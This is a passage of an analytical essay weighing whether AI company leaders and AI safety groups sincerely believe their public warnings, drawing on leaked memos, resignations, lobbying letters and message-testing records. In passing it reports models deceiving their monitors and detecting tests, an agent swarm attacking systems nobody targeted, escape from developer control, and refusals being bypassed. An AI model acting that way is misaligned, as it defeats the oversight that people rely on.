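Amodei wrote the better-known memo on 27 February 2026, within hours of OpenAI announcing a deal with the Pentagon. The Pentagon had just said it would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing to let the military use its AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. Amodei sent the 1,600-word memo to more than 2,000 employees, apparently over Slack, and The Information published it on 4 March. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, he called safeguards of the kind in OpenAI's contract "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater".

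The head of an AI company used the phrase "safety theater" to complain that a rival's safeguards would not work, though quoted on its own it sounds like an admission that safety is for show. He argued that an AI model cannot determine whether a human is overseeing a military decision, or whether the data it is analysing came from Americans. He added that people can often get round a model's refusals by giving it false information about the data.

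This fits his public warnings about misuse. It is slightly better evidence than an attack on OpenAI alone would be, because he was describing weaknesses of AI models in general, which Anthropic's own model, Claude, presumably shares. But he was angry with a competitor and had a strong motive to disparage its safeguards. None of the passages The Decoder quotes is about AI escaping human control, so the memo provides almost no evidence about whether he believes in that danger.

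Amodei also said that the Trump administration disliked Anthropic partly because "we've told the truth about a number of AI policy issues (like job displacement)". A chief executive who had invented the warnings would probably not admit it to 2,000 people, so the remark does not help show whether he was sincere.

Anthropic's CEO apologised on 5 March "for the tone" of the leaked memo. He said he had written it during a chaotic few hours and that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*). People often write more candidly in haste, but also less accurately, so his explanation is a reason not to treat every line of the memo as a settled belief.

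The memo does show that Amodei spoke differently in private and in public, but the difference concerned politics. He told staff that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because it had not donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise". On 3 March, the day before the leak, he said at a Morgan Stanley event that Anthropic and the Pentagon had "much more in common than we have differences". Both statements could be true, but he was more diplomatic in public.

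In an earlier message, leaked to WIRED and published in July 2025, Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states. He conceded that this would probably enrich dictators, and wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. But he also repeated his argument against large AI training centres in the region, that authoritarian governments could use powerful AI to gain military dominance. He had made a similar case publicly in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which argued that democracies should keep ahead of authoritarian states in AI. The message is good evidence that he would compromise a principle to raise money, but it is no evidence that he doubted the danger, which he described to his staff much as he had to the public.

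Amodei does not use either message to dismiss a danger that he stresses in public, and Mills does not report any executive doing so. This is only weak evidence of sincerity. Both messages went to many staff, who could easily leak them, and were about a government contract and fundraising, so Amodei had little reason to discuss any doubts he might have had about AI risk.

A better test would compare a specific public forecast with a private one from the same time. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If he told a colleague that week that such an attack was at least five years away, the two statements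 would conflict. The February memo can't be used for this comparison, because he wrote in September that he had become convinced of the need to slow down only "over the last few months".

### Employees who gave their names

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is stronger evidence of sincerity than an anonymous interview because he gave up his shares by leaving. He resigned after four months, and employees have to stay for six to keep their shares. Someone who regarded the warnings as a sales pitch would have had a good reason to wait another two months. Coxon told Mills (2026), in an earlier *Scoop*, that he no longer had anything to gain "by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

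He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. He stood to profit from his warning if frightening talk makes AI companies more valuable, and to lose money if it leads to strict regulation. His posts also made him famous, reaching more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Even so, sincere fear is the most natural explanation for why he left when he did.

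Coxon's resignation is weaker evidence of what anyone else believes. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* summarised it as a warning about what "his company believes", but Coxon had written only about "the people building AI". He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but worried that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". The only fear he thought his colleagues might be overdoing was their fear of rivals, which sometimes felt to him like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China and could help to justify pressing ahead.

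Some of the people Coxon was describing then gave their own views. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog, quotes Amodei as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Hubinger's reply is more informative because it embarrassed his employer shortly before it sold shares to the public, whereas Amodei would have found it hard to disown a warning so close to his own.

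Earlier insiders had accused the companies of telling the public too little. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter arguing that AI companies had substantial non-public information about the risks of their systems and only weak obligations to share it. The headline of Burga's Time article, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (2024), went further than the letter, since a company can keep information to itself without intending to conceal a danger. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left, even though he expected to lose his shares. OpenAI later said it would not take them back. Several other signatories stayed anonymous.

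Two years later, such views were much less risky to express. 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, a public statement warning of "a real risk" that AI would advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan were among them. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one. The Axios sources were more pessimistic about current models, but the general fear they described was already public by then.

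### Could alarming leaks be marketing?

Sceptics reply that talk of dangerous AI makes the products seem all-powerful. A leak can do this better than a press release because readers assume that nobody approved it. Describing a company's technology as "too powerful to release" also flatters it, and some of the anonymous sources might have spoken with their employers' permission.

Commercial motives explain only half of what the sources told Axios. A company would be glad for customers and investors to hear that its unreleased models are extraordinarily capable, but not that it may never be able to sell them, that they deceive the people monitoring them, or that its own staff expect executives to put profit first. Someone planting a story for commercial reasons would probably leave out those last three claims. A few of the two dozen sources could still have had commercial motives.

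Coxon fits the theory even less well. The Information thought his warning could complicate Anthropic's stock market launch, and he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside the company's San Francisco headquarters on the day of the launch. Former allies of Anthropic have also turned against it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

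Sceptics can find more support in the share price. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on 30 November, when Amodei published his second essay, according to a Reuters report that Parekh cites. The call to slow down AI did not frighten investors that morning and may have pleased them. But they may have liked the prospect of laws that would also restrain Anthropic's competitors, or the shares may have been recovering from a fall the week before. AI stocks had fallen during the warnings in September, so share prices have not consistently risen in response to warnings.

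Amodei has noticed that a reputation for safety can be useful. In the February memo he told staff that the public saw Anthropic as "the heroes" in its dispute with the Pentagon, and Claude briefly became the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store. But Anthropic's stand also led the government to order its agencies to stop using the company's technology within six months. Since Anthropic both gained and lost customers, commercial advantage doesn't obviously explain its position. The dispute was also about surveillance and weapons, not extinction.

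### Could the believers have selected themselves?

People who fear AI may be more likely to join these companies and, once there, to talk to reporters. Amodei made a version of this argument in the memo, writing that OpenAI's employees were "sort of a gullible bunch" because of "selection effects". The argument applies at least as well to Anthropic. Nolan reports that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and Amodei wrote in November that many recruits had joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice. Mills (2026) reported in an August *Scoop* that Amodei also worried people were joining for the wrong reasons, and that interviewers asked job candidates a blunt question about money.

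Anthropic probably does attract people who already think AI could be catastrophic, but this selection effect doesn't support the charge of deliberate exaggeration, because it makes staff more likely to be sincere when they warn of catastrophe. A sceptic cannot easily argue that someone sincerely believes these warnings and also uses them as cynical marketing, although a cynical executive could employ people who believe them.

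Self-selection is a much better objection to treating insiders' alarm as evidence that the danger is real. A company that hires mainly worried people is likely to have worried employees whether or not its models are dangerous. Their fear is more informative if it grows after they have seen the models, or if they point to specific test results. Coxon mentioned that models now detect when they are being tested, which outsiders can check. Alarm among employees who joined without strong views would also be informative. Anthropic has grown so fast that it must have some employees who joined without such views, but the published reports do not show which of the sources had changed their minds.

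### What could evaluators inside the companies add?

Leaks depend on what an insider happens to see and chooses to pass on. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would verify that a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and assess both how it trains models and the finished products. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

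In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had received such access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

Evaluators like these could put numbers on vague leaked claims. Mills's sources said that the strongest models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. An evaluator with the records could find out how many tests the company ran, how many failed, and whether failures became more common. A finding of few failures would also be informative, because the evaluator could have looked at all the tests, whereas someone with reassuring results has little reason to leak them.

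Access to drafts would also allow process tracing. Anthropic publishes risk reports with some passages removed, and an evaluator could compare the public version with the full one. If staff wrote that a dangerous outcome was "unlikely" and the published report called it "very unlikely", the evaluator could ask who changed the wording and whether new evidence justified it. The same method would show whether a warning had been made more frightening before publication. Evaluators could also check whether OpenAI really paused training in September and whether Anthropic delayed its next model for the reasons it gave.

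These arrangements have limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, while OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. Employees who know that evaluators can read their messages may discuss awkward subjects elsewhere. The evaluators' job is to check safety practices, so they have no obvious reason to read an executive's private messages about how to present a warning.

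They are also more likely to look for understatement than for overstatement, because people who choose this work usually take AI risk seriously and are there to catch companies that hide dangerous test results. Testing the sceptics' charge would also require asking them to report any public warning that the company's own results do not support.

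## Does private lobbying by AI companies contradict their public warnings?

AI companies also leave a private record when they lobby governments, and critics have used that record to argue that the companies don't believe their own warnings. The argument has three premises:

1. The company tells the public that AI is dangerous.
2. It works behind the scenes against a strict rule on AI.
3. A company that believed its own warning would want that rule.

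Documents can establish the first two. The third is an assumption about how people who believe a warning behave, and it is often false. A company may believe in the danger but think the rule would do nothing about it, or the rule may deal with a different danger from the one in the warning. The company may also think the rule would work and still not want to pay for it. Similarly, a fisherman who is convinced that cod are dying out may campaign for quotas and then privately ask the ministry for a large quota of his own, which is hypocritical but doesn't mean he is lying about the cod.

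Some critics also see bad faith when a company *supports* regulation, because large companies can afford rules that would ruin small competitors. Either suspicion may be right in a particular case. But if opposing a strict rule makes it more likely that a company is insincere, supporting the same rule must make it less likely. A critic who would call the company insincere either way is therefore not basing that judgment on its position on the rule.

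A lobbying paper shows a company stating different beliefs in private only if it describes the danger as smaller than the company's public warnings did. Even then, the company may only have been reassuring officials to get lighter rules.

### OpenAI and the European AI Act

On 16 May 2023, Altman told the US Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to revoke those licences. He then toured world capitals calling for global regulation. On 20 June, TIME published documents obtained from the European Commission through freedom-of-information requests. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, reported that OpenAI had been trying to weaken the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, which was then in draft.

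The most important document was a seven-page white paper that OpenAI sent to European officials in September 2022. The EU's draft AI Act would impose strict duties, such as human oversight, on "high-risk" systems, and some legislators wanted that category to cover general-purpose models. OpenAI wrote of the language model that preceded ChatGPT, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", but added that customers could put its capabilities to high-risk uses.

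In the white paper, "high-risk" was a legal category that depended largely on what people used a system for, such as deciding who gets a job. Quoted without that context, the sentence sounds like a private admission that AI is safe. OpenAI was also describing a model from 2020, while Altman was asking Congress to license the most powerful systems. He spoke eight months after the white paper, by which time OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The two statements don't contradict each other because they are about different systems at different times.

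In most of the white paper, OpenAI disputes the remedy. One draft clause would have denied an exemption to any company with reason to think that its system might be misused. OpenAI objected that this would encourage companies to "turn a blind eye to potential risks", and suggested exempting those that ruled out high-risk uses, checked regularly for misuse and took reasonable steps against it. The objection was fair, because the clause did penalise companies for looking for risks. The change would also have suited OpenAI, which said it already did most of these things. OpenAI also asked to make safety updates without a new official assessment each time, provided it withdrew any update that turned out to cause harm.

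OpenAI came closest to disputing a danger when it opposed an amendment on text that could "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic", preferring to rely on the Act's labelling rules. It wrote that it believed that, with its current safeguards, "GPT-3 or DALL·E output does not mislead people" (DALL·E was its image generator). Perrigo reports no public warning from the same months that would conflict with this claim by saying these products were deceiving people.

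OpenAI's meeting with the Commission on 31 March 2023 was much closer in time to Altman's speeches. According to the official record, OpenAI's staff demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features and told officials that the AI's instructions could be adjusted so that it refused, for example, to explain how to make dangerous substances. Perrigo points out that researchers had shown how to get round such refusals. If officials concluded that the refusals were reliable, they had heard too optimistic an account. This is still weak evidence about Altman's beliefs, because other people were speaking, an official wrote the summary, and the subject was a current product's safeguards.

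OpenAI's objections also soon became public. In May Altman told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the Act and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. He soon withdrew the threat. OpenAI told TIME that policymakers had asked for its comments in 2022 and that the Act had changed a great deal since.

The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 no longer suggested that general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk. It gave providers of powerful "foundation models" a shorter list of duties, which OpenAI supported. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another digital rights group, complained that OpenAI asked politicians for regulation and boasted about its safety measures, but refused when anyone proposed making those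 measures a legal minimum. His complaint is better supported than the charge that OpenAI didn't believe its own warnings. The white paper protected OpenAI from costs, and a company can want that whatever it thinks about future AI. The finished Act puts extra obligations on the most capable general-purpose models, as *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) explains. That is closer to what Altman requested in Congress than a high-risk label for every general-purpose model would have been.

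### The letters on California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety and security protocols. OpenAI and Anthropic both sent letters about it on 21 August but reached different conclusions.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, though its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Wiener that the company supported the aim of developing and deploying frontier AI safely. Kwon did not dispute that AI might help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. He argued that the federal government had the expertise to deal with such risks, that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation, and that engineers and companies might leave California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California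 AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). This is slightly unfair, because Kwon objected to state agencies enforcing the rules, but he never argued that the protocols would fail to make AI safer.

If OpenAI objected only to California setting such rules, one would expect it to back similar rules in Washington. Kwon named three federal bills that OpenAI supported. He said that one gave congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, another widened access to research tools, and the third funded AI education. He did not describe any of them as imposing a safety duty on developers. OpenAI was opposing binding rules and offering mostly voluntary ones instead, although there may have been no stronger federal bill with a chance of passing.

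Kwon's letter is also mild about the scale of the danger. He compared the coming change to "the creation of the telephone or the internet" and did not mention extinction or loss of control, although Altman had once called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. But Kwon did not deny that threat, and Altman's statement was nine years older. The press was quoting the letter within a day, so it hardly counts as a private record.

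Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was "not certain of this", according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Newsom vetoed the bill the following month. Anthropic (2025) endorsed California's next attempt, SB 53, although it still preferred federal rules, writing that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington". A company that thinks the danger is close has good reason to accept a second-best law now, so this endorsement is some evidence that Anthropic's warnings are sincere. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's willingness in 2024 to wait for Congress is some evidence against its sincerity. The two companies still disagreed about state law in September 2026, when Massachusetts considered requiring independent risk evaluations every four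 months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic's reputation for wanting strict rules is why a leak in October 2026 did it so much damage. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, sets out its main terms:

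- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other agency could suspend one.
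- Independent evaluators would check the companies' models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The companies could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.
- The federal law would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two members of the House had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that evaluators under Anthropic's draft could certify themselves, with no licence and no standards to meet. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI expected them to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The court would not have to defer to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would have to consider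 how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that it would not have to consider the harm of *not* blocking the model. Calvin, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", thought it would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was.

Anthropic's draft proposed a weaker remedy and protected the company, but it did not dispute the danger. In it, Anthropic proposed that Congress recognize in law that a model could escape control, and Hashim thinks the draft handles containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act does. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic believes in the danger, since the congressional offices already knew what the company said in public and would have noticed if the escape scenario had disappeared.

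Anthropic's lobbying does reveal a gap between the remedy it supported in public and the one it drafted in private. Since 2024 the company had said that Congress should override state safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard. When its draft bill leaked, a spokesperson defended it as a set of "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Within days Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his full answer. Cimino promised to bring the draft closer to the company's published framework. He also said that the damage thresholds came from California law, that courts should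 guard against abuse of the power to halt a model, and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted. Publicity prompted the promise to change the draft, whether the wording was careless or a concession that Anthropic hoped nobody would notice.

The draft also fits badly with Amodei's complaint that government is slow. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Since the state laws would be gone too, any stronger rule would have to come from Congress.

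Mowshowitz makes the best case that the draft shows disbelief in the public warnings. Cimino had compared halting a model to emergency action on workplace safety or chemical risks. Mowshowitz replied that weighing harms against benefits makes sense for those ordinary dangers, but that a mistake with frontier AI could be permanent. He thinks the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. One might expect a company that feared permanently losing control of AI to agree.

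But Anthropic had another reason to be wary of that power. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk in February, and Mowshowitz notes that the government had already in effect blocked one of its models, Fable 5, in a "terrible ad hoc fashion". Hashim thinks the draft came from a company trying to protect itself from a capricious administration. That is the most convincing explanation, and Anthropic could still have feared AI if it is true. It does suggest that in September 2026, when Amodei was publicly urging the industry to slow down, his lobbyists were giving a lot of weight to the more familiar fear of arbitrary government action.

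### Building what one calls dangerous

Critics make the same inference from what companies do, arguing that if Anthropic and OpenAI really thought AI might kill everyone, they would not be building it. Anthropic's original safety policy contained a limited version of this idea. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, described it as a pledge that if the company believed its tools had outgrown its ability to control them, "they would stop building them" (AI Now Institute, *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*). Anthropic has since dropped its promise to hold back unilaterally. West's colleague Heidy Khlaaf said the company was shedding a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself (AI Now Institute, *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*).

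The companies usually reply that someone less careful would build the technology anyway. Altman made this argument in a May 2015 email to Musk, before OpenAI existed, so he did not invent it later to defend a business, though he did want Musk's support. Anthropic adds that policymakers in Washington listen to a leading company, which can then argue for better rules.

Whether the reply is sound depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose a company thinks there is a 12% chance of catastrophe if it leaves the field to its rivals. It expects that staying would cut the risk by 4 percentage points through its own caution and influence, but add 2 points by speeding up the race. The total would be 10%, so a company that fears catastrophe should stay. If speeding up the race added 6 points instead, the total would be 14% and the company should leave. Two companies could therefore be equally afraid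 of AI and make opposite choices, only because they disagree about how much they speed up the race.

Continuing to build is therefore weak evidence of insincerity. If 90% of sincere companies would carry on, because they accept the reply or want the money, and 99% of insincere ones would, the likelihood ratio is only 1.1. That raises a 20% probability of deliberate exaggeration to about 22%. Stopping for good would be much more informative. A sincere company would be ten times as likely to do it as an insincere one, so it would lower the 20% to about 2%.

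The reply explains why a frightened company might build AI, but not why it would resist rules that also bind its rivals. A company that is racing only because others are should be unusually keen on a law that slows everyone down, even if it would lose its lead. The most useful evidence would therefore be how a company responds to a strict, enforceable rule that applies equally to its competitors. A sincere company should support such a rule or propose changes that keep it strict, while one using the reply as a pretext would find a fatal flaw in every such rule and name a new reckless rival whenever the old one fell behind. Internal plans would also help if they specified how large a lead the company needed before slowing down, and if outsiders could check what it did once it had that lead.

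By this test, Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 counts in its favour and the leaked bill counts against it. A company that thinks its rivals are reckless should be reluctant to make it harder for the government to block their models, unless it expects the government to use that power mainly against the company itself. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 counts against it for a similar reason, though less so if it really expected Congress to act. Cimino said that Amodei's proposals for slowing AI were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become legislation. If Anthropic's later drafts omit them while Amodei continues to call for them in public, that explanation will be much harder to accept.

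## What do the private records of AI safety organizations show?

Many of the nonprofits, funders and campaign groups that warn about AI depend on donations from people who fear it, so they too have a reason to sound alarmed, even though they have no models to sell. Their sincerity is harder to test than a company's because few of their private records are public. No leak or lawsuit is known to have exposed their internal emails on the scale of the Fox News or OpenAI cases. Critics have had to rely mostly on what the organizations published themselves, such as strategy papers, grant records, message tests and arguments on internet forums.

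No known document shows the leader of an AI safety organization privately disbelieving its public warnings. This is only weak evidence that the warnings are sincere, because outsiders have mostly seen what the organizations chose to publish.

### What OpenAI demanded from its critics

OpenAI came closer than anyone else to forcing AI safety groups to disclose their private records. In 2025 it used its legal fight with Musk to subpoena several small groups that had criticised its plans to become more of a for-profit company. One was Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation and had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* (2025) quotes a San Francisco Standard report that OpenAI asked Encode for any documents about Musk's involvement in its founding.

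OpenAI also subpoenaed The Midas Project, a tiny watchdog run by Tyler Johnston. He received two 15-page subpoenas, one for the organization and one for himself, according to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*. OpenAI wanted to know every source of the group's funding, and when and how much each donor gave. It also demanded the group's communications with journalists and lawmakers, The Decoder reports.

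Jason Kwon of OpenAI said the company was looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. Its lawyer Ann O'Leary said the groups kept avoiding the question of "who is really funding them". Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, thought OpenAI had "a hard time believing" that Encode's staff "actually care about this" (The Decoder quotes both). The documents about Musk and Meta that OpenAI wanted from Calvin do not exist, according to Gizmodo.

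OpenAI's subpoenas are not known to have produced any private messages about how dangerous people thought AI was. They were mostly aimed at other matters, such as whether Musk was funding the company's critics. Evidence of that would have shown that a critic had a rich backer with his own interests, but people can take money from an interested party and still mean what they say. The groups' communications with journalists and lawmakers might have been more useful, although people write those to persuade outsiders. The best evidence would be what staff told one another about the danger, but groups that have received one subpoena will probably be more careful about writing that down.

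### Nirit Weiss-Blatt's case

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, has made the most detailed public case against these organizations. In *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, an article published in Techdirt at the end of that year, Weiss-Blatt traced their money through public grant records and found that organizations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, had spent half a billion dollars on existential risk from AI since 2014. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy also supplied over 90% of the Center for AI Safety's funds. The center organized a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Musk had supplied nearly 90% of the funds of the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful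 models.

These figures show that a few donors paid for much of the alarm about AI, and the public had good reason to know that. But the donors were spending money rather than making it, and people seldom give away hundreds of millions of dollars to fight a danger they think is imaginary. Musk is a partial exception because he founded a competing AI company the same year.

Weiss-Blatt writes that many people who signed the pause letter "did not actually believe AI poses an existential risk" and signed to draw attention to other dangers. In the letter, the signers asked whether humanity should develop minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". This matters for the charge of exaggeration because a reader who assumed that every signer shared that worry would have overestimated how many experts did.

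Some signatories' beliefs did differ from what they seemed to endorse, but these doubters did not organize the letter. The letter also raised several concerns, and people often sign petitions they only partly agree with. It would be much more damaging if the institute's staff had known that most signatories rejected the extinction risk and had then presented the list as proof that experts accepted it.

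The Center for AI Safety avoided some of this trouble by limiting its statement to 22 words, which asked only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the center kept it that short because the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the New York Times that a long menu of proposals "dilutes the message". The center chose the short version to be persuasive, and the statement did not show the signatories' disagreements. But everyone who signed it could honestly agree with it, and Hendrycks explained the choice to a newspaper in the same week.

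Later critics have focused on coordination. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleges a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown through political action committees, philanthropies, research nonprofits and advocacy groups. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that some AI safety groups were sponsoring social media posts and working with influencers such as the author and YouTuber Hank Green. One eight-week fellowship required online creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, such as workplace automation or the risk of catastrophe.

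Sponsored posts mislead viewers if the creator hides the payment, and it is reasonable to ask whether the fellowship would have accepted someone who wasn't worried about AI. But neither practice is evidence that the sponsors disbelieve the message, since anti-smoking campaigns also buy advertisements, coordinate with allies and plan ahead.

### When does testing a message become exaggeration?

Weiss-Blatt has also criticised safety groups for testing which words frighten people most. According to a summary in the newsletter Ben's Bites, Weiss-Blatt argues that groups such as the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory survey the public to find the narratives that best convince people AI will cause extinction, then tailor those narratives by age, gender and politics. For example, "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats.

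The tests certainly happened, because the Campaign for AI Safety reported them itself. In a 2023 update, its organizer, Nik Samoylov, described a search for a better phrase than "godlike AI", which older people had responded to poorly. The campaign scored each alternative on how agreeable and how concerning people found it.

| Phrase | Compared with "godlike AI" |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligent AI species" | More agreeable, less concerning |
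| "AI that is smarter than us like we're smarter than 2-year-olds" | More agreeable, less concerning |
| "Uncontrollable AI" | More concerning, less agreeable |
| "Killer AI" | More concerning, less agreeable |

No similar term beat "godlike AI" on both counts, so the campaign kept it as a "decent working term". Samoylov was also testing billboards and a radio advertisement in Cairns, Australia. He invited readers to submit narratives for a planned handbook on how to communicate existential risk and call for a moratorium.

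Charities, health agencies and political parties all test their wording, and a sincere campaigner has as much reason as a cynical one to avoid phrases that put people off. Testing still looks bad because people might expect a group that believes it has a simple and terrible truth to just tell it. The important question is whether testing changes the claim or only the wording. A campaigner could call the same system "dangerous" in Texas and "superintelligent" in Vermont without contradiction, since both words can describe it.

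Suppose instead that a campaign's staff privately put the chance of extinction at 10%. They test "AI could kill everyone" against "AI will kill everyone", find that "will" scores higher, and print it. That would be deliberate exaggeration. It would also be deliberate exaggeration to tell one audience that the danger was two years away and another that it was twenty, if the staff believed only one of those. An investigator would look for the kind of edit that British officials made to the Iraq dossier, such as removing "probably" without new evidence. In a campaign's files, the telling evidence would be a memo that cites a survey score as the reason for changing a probability or a date, but nobody has produced one.

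Some of the tests suggest that talking about extinction isn't even a good way to stir up the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that campaigns centred on existential risk had failed to produce lasting mobilization. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, find exponential growth hard to grasp, and can't connect extinction with their own lives. They become more concerned when the subject is lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. The Centre for Future Generations, which co-wrote the study, singles out risks to jobs and to children.

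If that is right, an organization that cared only about alarming people would talk less about extinction. Persisting with an unpopular message is modest evidence that an organization believes it, though it could also persist because its donors want to hear about extinction. The study also gives sincere groups an incentive to campaign on jobs while privately caring mostly about extinction. That would hide their main reason for campaigning, but it would make them sound less alarmed than they are.

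### MIRI's plan to be blunt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, decided against that approach. In the communications strategy it published in May 2024, MIRI (2024) said it aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It thought politicians would pass strong enough laws only once they understood that if anyone builds a misaligned AI more intelligent than people, it "will kill everyone, including their children".

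Advisers had urged MIRI to be more diplomatic and save its credibility for winnable fights. It declined, partly because it thought audiences could tell when they were being manipulated, and partly because it thought only the full message could justify what it was asking for. It planned both "rock" content, such as books and a website that would last for years, and "wave" content that would follow the news and lead people back to the books. It wanted to hire writers who could stick to valid arguments, and to keep talking to technical experts because they could hold it to a high standard.

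MIRI planned a short popular book and, separately, an online reference for "the nuance and complexity" that it would have to leave out of the book. A critic could compare this to the Iraq dossier, where leaving out the nuance was the offence. But MIRI meant to publish the missing material where any reader could find it, whereas the British government kept its doubts secret. The book's readers might still not look at the online reference.

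MIRI published this strategy, so it is a public statement and cannot confirm that the staff believe what they say. It is still a useful benchmark because it commits MIRI to saying in public exactly what it thinks in private. A leaked email in which a MIRI leader put the danger at 5% would therefore be far more damaging than the same email from a group that had made no such promise. MIRI may also be sincere and wrong. "Will kill everyone" is a very confident forecast, and if the evidence supports only "might", MIRI is inflating the threat even if its staff believe the forecast.

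### The accusation that advocates hide their alarm

The strategy also claims that many people at other safety organizations agree with MIRI in private, "but in public, they say the watered-down version". If so, the field's private records would show that these people understate their concerns in public, the reverse of what Huang and Weiss-Blatt suspect.

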